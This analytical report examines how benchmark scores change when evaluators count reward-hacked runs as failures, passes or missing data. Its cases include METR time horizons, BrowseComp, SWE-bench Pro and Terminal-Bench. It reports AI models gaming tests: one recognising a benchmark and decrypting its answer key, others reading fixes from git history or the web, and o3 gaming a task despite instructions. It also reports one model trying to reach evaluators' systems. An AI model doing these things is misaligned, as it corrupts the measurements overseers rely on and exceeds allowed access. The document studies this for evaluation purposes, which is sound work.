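METR changed its task suite between Codex-Max and GPT-5.4, so the ratios in the table below are not exactly comparable. When it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, using the new tasks and different testing software. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The change of suite could therefore explain some of the difference between models, but probably not a rise in the ratio from 1.4 to 24.

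The counting rule also changes how fast OpenAI's models appear to have improved. Under the failure rule, the horizon rose from 2.75 hours for Codex-Max to 11.3 hours for Sol in about seven months, doubling every three and a half months. Under the pass rule, it rose from 3.8 hours to more than 270 hours, doubling every five weeks or less. The failure-rule rate is fairly close to METR's doubling time of 131 days for leading models from all developers. The pass-rule rate depends almost entirely on Sol's result, which is far beyond what the suite can measure.

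| Model and date | Suite | Gamed runs failed | Gamed runs dropped | Gamed runs passed | Highest ÷ lowest | METR's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, April 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | – | – | – | Successful hacks get no credit |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | – | – | – | Similar models unlikely to pose the risks it assessed |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 45 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | – | 3 h 48 min (upper limit 10 h) | 1.4 | Low risk under either rule |
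| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without seven faulty tasks | 1.0 | 3 h 28 min | – | 5 h 15 min (2 to 17.4 h) | 1.5 | Risk assessment unchanged |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 (second-hand figures) | 1.1 | 5.7 h | – | 13 h | 2.3 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 1.1 | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) | More than 270 h | About 24 or more | No estimate robust; model not significantly beyond the state of the art |

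## Recounted scores on other benchmarks

Evaluators other than METR mostly publish pass rates, and their corrections for gaming range from a tenth of a percentage point to more than 20 points. Some evaluators mark gamed passes as wrong in the results they already have. Others close the loophole and run the model again, which usually lowers the score less because the model can legitimately solve some of the tasks it gamed before.

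### Answers found online

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that an agent answers by searching the web. Its encrypted answer key is also on the web. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that its question was from a test, worked through a list of known benchmarks and identified BrowseComp. It found the encryption method and password in public source code and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

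In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after improving its cheating detection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the new pipeline found three unintended solutions in the model's best single-agent results that the old one had missed. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, reports that marking nine such solutions wrong lowered its score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

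For its multi-agent results, where one agent delegates the research to others, Anthropic instead blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran the flagged questions. Opus 4.6 still got eight of its 11 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Sonnet 4.6 got five of its 11 right and fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered each model's score by 0.87 points.

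Scoring the two setups under different rules slightly inflates the multi-agent setup's lead. Opus 4.6 scores 2.8 points higher with multiple agents than with one, but marking the flagged answers wrong in both setups would cut that lead to 2.2 points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic re-grades an answer as incorrect if it confirms that the model took the answer from a page discussing the exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every transcript from the version with web search, and staff check the ones it flags. The improved pipeline caught three more cases, and Opus 4.6's score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

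The corrections on this exam and on single-agent BrowseComp cover only the cases the earlier checks missed. Anthropic did not publish the scores it would have reported with no checks, so the full effect of its rule could be larger.

### Fixes left in the repository

OpenAI encouraged evaluators to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro after concluding that the older benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal. But SWE-bench Pro also leaked solutions. Each of its 731 public tasks gives the agent a software project as it stood before a particular change, but the official task images also included later versions of the project. An agent could therefore display the real fix with an ordinary command in Git, the version-control system.

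*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, measured the effect by comparing the official images with copies that had the same files but no future history. Each model ran five times on every task, without internet access. The table gives results for five of the 13 proprietary models compared. The last column is the share of tasks that a model solved after displaying the exact change that fixed the bug.

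| Model | Official images | Future history removed | Change in points | Solved after displaying the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | −1.12 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | −3.32 | 5.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | +0.50 | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | −6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | −3.66 | 4.32% |

Removing the history changed the ranking. Opus 4.6 fell from third place to eighth, and GPT-5.4 lost first place to GPT-5.3 Codex. The new lead is only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, but the drop in Opus 4.6's score is too large to be chance. Most other models' scores changed by less than a point.

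If Gupta and colleagues had kept the original runs and counted every pass in the last column as a failure, GPT-5.4 would have lost 5.33 points. It lost only 3.32 when they removed the history, probably because it could solve some of those tasks without seeing the fix. Opus 4.6 lost more than its share in the last column. That column leaves out runs in which an agent found the fix another way, such as by printing the whole history or reading a later change that contained the same code.

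The team also tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell from 57.75% to 43.39% without the future history, the largest drop in the study. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.40% on the official images and 49.68% without the history, so it rarely used the leak on its own. When the researchers told it to inspect a file's history before every edit, its score on the official images rose to 66.81%, higher than any of the 13 proprietary models. It would be odd to call this cheating, since the model was following instructions, but the score still doesn't measure how well it repairs software.

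Poolside, an AI developer, found the same leak when a training run of its Laguna M.1 model improved by 20% over a weekend. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) puts the run's new score at about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the jump did not appear on other benchmarks. They removed the history, but then found further gaming. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores only from patched images, so there are no earlier scores to compare the final ones with. Poolside found no significant hacking in the patched runs.

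### Closing off the web as well

Gupta and colleagues turned off internet access in both conditions, so they measured only the leak from the project history. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tested leaks from both the project history and the internet. Its strict harness, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, hides the history and blocks the web except for approved sources of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% in the standard harness to 73.0% in the strict one. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

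Jain also had an AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's transcripts from SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the model found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history. If the 63% of successful runs that retrieved the answer were counted as failures, the model would score about 32%, less than half its score in the strict harness. Opus 4.8 evidently looked up many fixes it could have worked out itself.

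The strict harness blocks web access, so it also stops the agent from reading documentation or looking up an unfamiliar error, as a programmer would. Some of the 14-point drop could come from losing that legitimate help. The auditor may also have misjudged some transcripts, so the score without gaming is uncertain.

Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, include 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Opus 4.8 at maximum effort stayed first after the recount, although its score dropped from 91.16% to 82.03%. Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to eighth, even though its score also dropped. Among Anthropic's models at maximum effort, the loss grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models did not show the same growth.

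For Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, Jain at Cursor found a difference of less than one point between the two harnesses, while Gupta and colleagues at AWS found a difference of 6.87 points from the history alone. The results probably differ because the two teams used different harnesses and prompts. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to hack. A correction measured in one setup therefore can't be subtracted from a score obtained in another.

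Treating an outside evaluator's lower score as a recount is also risky, because the difference may come from the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, reports results for GPT-5.4 with both the history and GitHub blocked. The model scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness, three points below the 57.7% that OpenAI had reported. Closing the leak could explain that drop, but the same model scored 50.5% in a plain command-line harness with the leak also closed, so changing the harness moved the score more than the supposed correction did. For Opus 4.6, CAIS got 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

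### Disqualified leaderboard entries

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has a public leaderboard to which companies submit their own agents. Under rules the organisers announced for version 2.0, a run scores 0 if the model games the benchmark by exploiting a loophole, such as finding the solution online. If the company cheats by altering the benchmark or giving its agent information about particular tasks, the organisers remove the whole entry.

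Terminal-Bench penalized ForgeCode, whose agent had downloaded solutions into its own instruction file in several runs. It removed Pilot, an agent whose setup had uploaded the test files for each task, and OB-1, which had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program. Terminal-Bench did not publish scores before and after these decisions, so their effect on the ratings is unknown.

The earlier case of OB-1 shows that a corrected entry can keep its rank. OB-1's developer had changed the task time limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company resubmitted with the proper limits and OB-1 was again the highest-scoring agent.

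*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 142 passes from eight Terminal-Bench 2 entries and confirmed four of them (2.8%) as hacks. Counting 2.8% of an entry's passes as failures would lower a score of 60% to about 58.3%. If all four hacks came from one entry, only that entry's score would fall, and it would fall by more.

### Why a gaming rate does not give the score shift

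A gaming rate is the share of runs in which a model cheats, while a score shift is the number of points a correction adds or removes. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security startup, reported gaming rates for 20 models, including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant.

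Nobody can turn these rates into corrected benchmark scores, because Gray Swan counts every run in which the agent cheated, whether or not the trick worked. Its definition also covers actions that would not fool a grader. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using. For a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs, a recount could therefore remove anything from zero to 62.8 points.

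Cheating rates also vary with the test. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's cybersecurity runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), where researchers planted optional shortcuts in three machine learning tasks, its overall rate was 50.0%. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt reduced its rate from 62.2% to 37.8%. Average rates for the six models in *BAITBENCH* ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. The lowest was for a Kimi model that often ran no experiments. In runs that recorded at least one, its rate was 46.8%.

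ImpossibleBench, built by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, consists of coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so its score is the rate of successful gaming. Counting those passes as failures would reduce every model's score to zero. Hamin and Edelman report that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. These rates don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because a model might cheat less often if it could do the task honestly.

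*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* proposes a less extreme version called CapCode, which uses randomised tests to keep the best possible honest score below 100%. If the limit is 60% and a model scores 75%, gaming probably accounts for at least 15 points. It could account for more, because the model might have scored below 60% without gaming. A score below 60% would not rule out gaming.

For tasks with continuous scores, *SpecBench* (2026) reports both a "hacking rate", the percentage of tasks on which the agent hacked, and a "hacking gap". The gap is the program's improvement over the starting version on a public test, which the agent can see, minus its improvement on a more realistic private test. If a program becomes 200% faster on the public test but only 20% faster on the private one, the gap is 180 percentage points. An agent could have a low rate and a large gap if it rarely games the test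 but fakes large speed-ups when it does.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, accepted a fake solution. One fake solution was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. Exploiting these flaws could add up to 23 points to the score of a model that would otherwise fail all 23 tasks, but would add nothing for a model that can solve them honestly. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, only 2 of 62 tasks had such a flaw.

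### What makes a correction large

The table puts these corrections beside two from earlier in the report, *OWE-Bench* and Frontier Science.

| Benchmark and model | Correction | Before | After | Effect on rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *OWE-Bench*, 14 models | Eight runs set to zero | – | At most 0.13 points lower | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.6 | Three more answers failed | 53.1% | 53.0% | – |
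| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | Three more answers failed | 83.97% | 83.73% | Still ahead of Sonnet 4.6 |
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | Nine more answers failed | 74.72% | 74.01% | Still behind Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 (Gupta and colleagues) | New runs without future history | 57.45% | 50.58% | 3rd to 8th of 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 (Jain) | New runs without history or open web | 79.15% | 71.60% | 9th to 18th of 18 |
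| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 (Jain) | New runs without history or open web | 74.7% | 54.0% | – |
| Frontier Science, two models combined | 331 passes failed | 51% | 17% | – |

The large score shifts come from benchmarks whose tasks have published solutions that the agent can easily reach. Every SWE-bench Pro task comes from a real change to a software project, so an agent can look up the solution to almost any of them. Frontier Science has the same weakness. BrowseComp's answers are also online, but a model has to identify the benchmark and decrypt the answer file, which few runs managed.

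Recounting also changes scores more when agents can satisfy the grader without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, found successful cheating in 4.8% of logs on CVE-Bench, where the grader accepted crashed servers, but in 0.3% on Cybench, where cheating required finding a posted solution online. There were only four such cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, so correcting them would leave the other models' scores unchanged. Letting agents see the grader may have a similar effect, as METR suggested for o3 on RE-Bench. *OWE-Bench* kept its grader out of agents' reach.

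The number of tasks also matters. One BrowseComp question is worth 0.08 points, while one of the 26 tasks in *OWE-Bench* is worth up to 3.8. Gaming a single task can therefore noticeably change a model's score on a small benchmark, especially if few models can do that task honestly. The effect of a faked result is larger when scores are uncapped.

Correcting for gaming does not repair other grading errors. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by ddkang that introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such flaws, gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent had to calculate the duration of a route and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. The agent had not gamed anything, so a recount that removed only gamed passes would still count this answer as correct.

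A correction reverses the order of two models when the leader loses more points than the other model and the difference is larger than its lead. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.3 Codex by 1.33 points, but it fell behind when Gupta and colleagues removed the history because it lost 2.20 points more than GPT-5.3 Codex did. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 by 9.25 points with a single agent, and the correction widened its lead to 9.72 points.

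## What a gamed run says about ability, and what the range means

Reruns with the loopholes closed suggest that models can complete some of the tasks they game without cheating, but the original runs don't show how many. Evaluators who apply different counting rules to the same runs are partly asking different questions and partly making different guesses about what the models could have done without cheating.

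### Readings of a gamed pass

The simplest reading is that a gamed pass shows no ability at the task, so it should count as a failure. METR's standard rule and the one in *OWE-Bench* both fit this reading. When o3 returned a result that the grader had already computed, the run gave no evidence of how well o3 writes fast kernels. Hamin and Edelman also argue that giving credit for loopholes unfairly disadvantages models that respect the intent of the instructions.

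The failure rule, which counts gamed runs as failures, correctly gives the rate at which a model did the tasks as set. But using that rate to judge what the model could do assumes that it would have failed every task it gamed. A gamed run doesn't show that the model could do the task, but it may have been able to, just as a student who copies an exam answer may know it.

Some gamed runs also show a skill that matters for safety but isn't the one being tested. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Zero is the right score for that task, but it leaves out most of what someone assessing cyber risk would want to know.

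METR records this kind of evidence separately from its time horizons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) charts incidents, some of them cases of cheating on METR's own tasks, by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it did to hide this. This is a better use of the evidence than the pass rule, which could credit a model with ten hours of engineering for an exploit that took it a few minutes.

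An exploit is also stronger evidence of risk when the same weakness exists outside the test. Some models crashed the server on CVE-Bench by flooding it with traffic, and an attacker can do the same to a real server. But someone fixing a real bug can't look up a future version of the project, so finding a fix that way in a test is weak evidence of how useful or dangerous the model is elsewhere.

A gamed pass can also be read as a missing observation. If a capability is what a model would reliably do when it tried, a run in which it never tried the task doesn't show whether it has the capability. METR's 71-hour estimate for Sol and the "hack-free win rate" in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* both follow this reading by excluding gamed runs. The reading describes the evidence accurately, but it doesn't justify excluding those runs, because that assumes the model would have succeeded on them at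 the same rate as on the others.

Finally, a gamed pass may be a fair solution to a badly specified task. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. METR acknowledges that a model might treat a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the tasks call for hacking.

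An evaluator can test whether the model misunderstood the task by stating the rule clearly and running the task again. If the model stops gaming the task, the original wording was probably at fault. If it continues, as o3 mostly did, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. Even when the wording was at fault, the pass shows only that the model met the task as written. To measure the intended skill, the evaluator has to fix the wording and collect new runs.

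### Why the choice of gamed tasks matters

The missing number is q, the honest-success share, and its value depends on which tasks the model games.

Suppose that, without gaming, a model succeeds in 90% of its runs on easy tasks and 10% of its runs on hard tasks. With 50 runs on each, it would score 50%. Suppose instead that it games 20 of the 100 runs and the grader accepts all 20.

| Runs the model games | q | Gamed runs failed | Gamed runs dropped | Gamed runs passed | Score if always honest |
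| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 hard runs | 10% | 48% | 60% | 68% | 50% |
| 20 easy runs | 90% | 32% | 40% | 52% | 50% |

If the model games tasks it mostly can't do, counting those runs as failures gives a nearly correct estimate of its ability, and dropping them overstates it by ten points. If it games tasks it could have done anyway, counting the runs as passes comes closest, and counting them as failures understates its ability by 18 points. The transcripts alone may not show which case applies, because in both the model took the shortcut before making a full attempt.

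A fair amount of evidence suggests that models game hard tasks more than easy ones. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. It said agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' summary of the findings, *Landmark new METR report*. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploits were rare on chains of one or two steps and much more common on chains of five.

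Luo and colleagues' results for two Anthropic models support the same conclusion. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 SWE-bench Pro tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, and 12 of the 13 that Fable 5 had passed without cheating, which suggests that the tasks Fable 5 gamed were harder on average. Fable 5.1 cheated on only four tasks, so it passed between 20 and 24 of the 36 honestly. If Fable 5 had the same underlying ability, its q was between 56% and 67%, meaning it could have solved more than half of the gamed tasks honestly.

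Other results suggest that convenience also affects how often agents game a task. *BAITBENCH* found less gaming on larger datasets and attributes this to honest patterns being easier to learn from more data, which fits the idea that difficulty drives gaming. But the lowest rate it highlights, 16.3% compared with 57.1% overall, was on a classification task with no signal in the data, where honest work should have been least rewarding. *BAITBENCH* also predicts that agents will take a shortcut more often when it is the easiest way to get a high score. Difficulty and convenience are just as hard to separate in o3's gaming of RE-Bench.

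### What happens when the instructions change

METR tested whether changing the instructions would stop o3 from gaming Optimize LLM Foundry, a RE-Bench task in which an agent has to speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. METR recorded whether o3's first response described a plan to game the task. Plain requests not to cheat had almost no effect. Even when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to game the task in 14 of 20 runs.

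With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval around that 70% rate is about 46% to 88%, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. METR also expected o3 to recognise the scientific story as contrived, and o3 might have behaved differently if the stakes had seemed real. OpenAI's usage filter blocked some prompts, which METR reran. If the filter blocked a larger share of the runs in which o3 was gaming than of the others, the true rate was higher.

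A software engineer later repeated the experiment during a one-week course project, using a public version of the task and a language model as judge. With the original prompt, o3 gamed all ten runs. Telling it that it couldn't copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did longer, clearer instructions. The engineer noticed that o3 sometimes wrote about the task as if it were a competition, and added a sentence saying that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification. With that sentence, o3 gamed three of ten runs and tried plausible ways to speed up the training in the other seven.

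A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, even though the samples were small and the engineer tried several wordings. But o3 went back to gaming in a version written like a casual request from a colleague. *BAITBENCH* found a much smaller average effect across its models. Telling them not to rely on strategies that would fail to generalise cut gaming by 6.2 percentage points (confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5) from a starting rate above 50%.

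Neither experiment on o3 gives a value for q. METR recorded plans, and the engineer counted genuine attempts without reporting how many produced a valid speed-up. The wording could also affect honest performance, since a model warned about disqualification might avoid a legitimate but unusual optimisation.

The design of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) could separate these effects. The paper starts from the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and adds two loopholes, a hidden solution and readable test files, with software that records whether an agent uses either. It compares five kinds of prompt that reveal different amounts about the loopholes. If an agent hacks a task under one prompt but not under another, its pass rate under the second estimates q for that task.

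### What happens when evaluators repair the task

Repairing a task removes the exploit without relying on the model to follow an instruction. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR revised or removed easily gamed tasks. It also reported estimates for a few models on the old and new task suites, using the same testing software for both. The horizon rose from 78 to 119 minutes for o3 and fell from 59 to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

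o3 often gamed tasks, so its increase is what we would expect if it could do some of the repaired tasks honestly. But METR also added new tasks and corrected some human times in the same update, and it did not report results for the repaired tasks separately. The two intervals for o3 also overlap widely, so the comparison gives no usable estimate of q.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* is a rare paper that reports results from both before and after hardening the test environment, mainly by protecting the grader and restricting file access. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, but the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Either most of the runs with exploits must have been replaced by runs that succeeded without one, or the exploits hadn't been earning much credit.

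If closing a loophole changes nothing else, we can estimate q by comparing the points that came from gamed passes with the points the model lost:

q = 1 − (points lost after closing the loophole ÷ points from gamed passes)

If every exploit in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* had counted as a success, q would be 1 − 0.4/5.7, or 93%. This estimate is rough, because an error of one percentage point in either success rate would change q by about 18 points. The next table applies the same calculation to corrections described in the previous section.

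| Benchmark and model | What the evaluator did | From gamed passes | Lost | Implied q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic blocked leaked answers and reran the questions | 11 questions | 3 questions | 73% |
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 11 questions | 6 questions | 45% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | Jain hid the project history and restricted the web | 54.9 points | 14.1 points | 74% |
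| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | Gupta and colleagues removed the future history | 5.33 points | 3.32 points | 38% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 4.32 points | 3.66 points | 15% |

The values range from 15% to 74%, so no single credit weight would suit all these models. The BrowseComp figures are the most direct because Anthropic reran the questions it had flagged, but they cover only 11 questions per model. If Opus 4.8 lost some points because it could no longer make legitimate web searches, its true q is above 74%. Gupta and colleagues missed some gamed passes, which lowers their estimates, and for Opus 4.6 the formula would even give a negative q.

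Few studies measure how often a model succeeds honestly on the same tasks it has gamed, and none of these results comes from METR's long tasks. A model may well be able to fix most of the bugs whose solutions it looked up, but fail at most of the day-long projects it gamed.

### The range as bounds on an unknown

When part of the data is missing and nobody knows why, economists can report every value that fits the data and the assumptions they can defend, instead of choosing one assumption that gives a single answer. Manski (2026) calls this method partial identification in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

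For a benchmark, the unknown is the success rate the model would have if it worked honestly on every run. It has two parts:

honest success rate = (success rate in honest runs × share of honest runs) + (honest success rate in gamed runs × share of gamed runs)

The evaluator can observe everything in this equation except the honest success rate in gamed runs, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible total, and setting it to 1 gives the highest. The difference between them equals the share of gamed runs.

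In the earlier example, 100 runs included 30 honest passes and 20 gamed passes. Counting the gamed passes as failures gives a score of 30%, and counting them as passes gives 50%. That is the full range only if the other 50 runs were honest failures. If 30 of them were failed attempts at gaming, the model might have passed those by working honestly, and the upper limit rises to 80%. An evaluator who publishes 30% to 50% has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the model would have failed all of those runs even if it had worked honestly.

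Dropping all 50 gamed runs gives 60%. This relies on the missing-at-random assumption, that whether we can see an outcome is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski argues that this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful here, because the model's behaviour determines which runs are gamed, and it may game a run because the honest work is going badly.

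A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs. With 100 independent runs, the 95% interval around the lower figure of 30% extends about nine points either way, and with 10,000 runs it extends less than one point. But if the model games at the same rate, the range remains 30% to 50%, because the additional runs contain the same proportion of unknown outcomes. Narrowing the range takes better data, such as runs with the loophole closed.

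The middle of the range isn't a better estimate either. A score of 40% would be right if the model could do half of its gamed tasks honestly, but nothing in the original runs makes half more likely than 10% or 90% of those tasks.

The difference between the range and its midpoint matters even more for time horizons. In the earlier two-point example of the fitted curve, a model honestly passed six of 20 runs on 16-hour tasks and gamed eight more. Its horizon is 9.5 hours if the gamed passes fail and 141 hours if they count. If q were 50%, it would have passed ten of the 20 runs honestly, for a horizon of 16 hours. Even a q of 75% gives only 28 hours. Most of the range therefore applies only if the model could have honestly passed more than 75% of the runs it gamed.

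One objection to such ranges is that they are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but later concluded that the ranges it produced were too wide to be of use. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data support, and that stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions, which people have less reason to believe. This reply is persuasive for benchmarks, because a single figure would only hide the assumption about q. But a range of 30% to 80% is still not very informative, so the practical question is which extra assumptions are worth making.

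Manski describes an assumption that evaluators could use, which is that several groups share the same underlying rate. If they do, that rate must lie where the groups' ranges overlap. Suppose an evaluator tries two prompts. With the first, 30% of runs are honest passes and 30% are gamed, so the range is 30% to 60%. With the second, 45% are honest passes and 25% are gamed, so the range is 45% to 70%. If the prompts don't affect how well the model does honest work, its ability must lie between 45% and 60%. A prompt that makes the model more careful or more timid would break that condition, and the narrower range could then be wrong.

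### Why the ends can also be wrong

The failure-rule score is a lower limit only if the evaluator has found all the gaming. Suppose the evaluator in the example confirms 16 gamed passes and leaves the other 34 passes in the score. Tests show only that its monitor catches between 60% and 95% of gamed passes. The true number of gamed passes is then between about 17 and 27, so between 23 and 33 passes are honest. The evaluator would publish 34% as the lower end of the range, but it should be 23%.

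*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for labels assigned by language models, using limits on a classifier's accuracy to set limits on how common something is. It also warns against relying on agreement between models. Because models often share training data and methods, their mistakes can be related in many ways. Three reviewer models that all clear a run may miss the same kind of gaming, so an evaluator needs to check them against examples with trustworthy labels.

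True ability can also be higher than the pass-rule score. A poor harness may keep a model from performing as well as it can, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate, and a broken task may reject correct work. Without the seven faulty tasks, METR's pass-rule estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 5 hours 15 minutes, well above both of its full-suite estimates. That figure is biased upward, but the range from a recount does not account for faulty tasks.

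Time horizons pose a further problem, because extra passes on short tasks can lower the estimate. Suppose a model honestly passes 80% of its runs on 4-hour tasks and 30% on 16-hour tasks, and games another 10% and 40% respectively. Its horizon is 9.5 hours if all the gamed runs count as failures and 38 hours if they all count as passes. But if it could have done the gamed long tasks honestly and not the gamed short ones, its horizon would be 141 hours. An evaluator could reasonably assume that no model has such an odd pattern of ability, but without that assumption, the failure-rule and pass-rule estimates do not give the full range of possible horizons.

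### What "11 to 270 hours" says about Sol

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol has all of these weaknesses. The lower figure depends on the runs METR accepted as legitimate, so it is too high if METR missed some gaming on long tasks. For the upper figure, METR said only that the estimate was beyond 270 hours and published no interval for it. That number comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the longest task in the suite, and it doesn't set an upper limit on the model's ability.

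Sol's accepted honest work reasonably supports a horizon of around 11 hours, with a large margin of error, but METR's runs don't show how much more it could have done without cheating. Sol also cheated in every run of several long tasks. That finding doesn't depend on the counting rule, and it is useful evidence about how the model behaves when a task is hard or an exploit is available.

The range doesn't show that Sol can complete a 270-hour project, since nobody gave it one. It also doesn't mean that Sol's real horizon has a 95% chance of falling between the two figures, or that it lies somewhere in the middle. The ordinary average of 11.3 and 270 is about 141 hours, and the geometric mean, a more natural midpoint for quantities that grow by doubling, is 55 hours, but both are only arithmetic on the two endpoints. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, which also looks like a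 compromise but depends on which tasks happened to remain.

At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This ranking fairly describes how much of METR's suite each model completed under the failure rule, although the intervals for Sol and Mythos overlap. It doesn't show that Mythos is the more capable engineer, because the order might be reversed if Sol could have done most of the long tasks it gamed.

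METR narrowed the range by using OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, neither of which came from the recount. In Manski's terms, it accepted stronger assumptions to reach a more useful conclusion.

AISI cites the Sol evaluation as an example of how cheating can disrupt a test and, in the worst case, invalidate the results entirely. The main problem with Sol's long tasks was that METR lacked honest attempts at them. Better detection would not have solved this, because METR already knew that the model had cheated. Both exploits METR described depended on hidden information, which an evaluator could move out of the agent's reach before rerunning the tasks.

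## Sensitivity analysis and reporting

An evaluator who doesn't know q, the honest-success share, can still work out how much it matters. Benchmark scores usually inform a decision with a threshold, such as whether a model is good enough to buy or capable enough to need extra safeguards. If every plausible value of q leaves the model on the same side of the threshold, the decision is the same whichever value is correct.

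### Finding the value of q that changes a decision

If n runs include s honest passes and h gamed passes, the score the model would have earned by working honestly is

score = (s + qh) / n

Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for q gives the tipping value,

q* = (nT − s) / h

In the running example, 100 runs include 30 honest passes and 20 gamed ones. For a threshold of 45%, q* is (45 − 30) / 20, or 0.75, so the model reaches the threshold only if it could have passed at least 15 of the 20 gamed runs honestly. A threshold of 55% gives a q* of 1.25, which is impossible, so the model falls short even if every gamed run counts as a pass. A threshold of 25% gives a negative q*, because the honest passes alone are enough.

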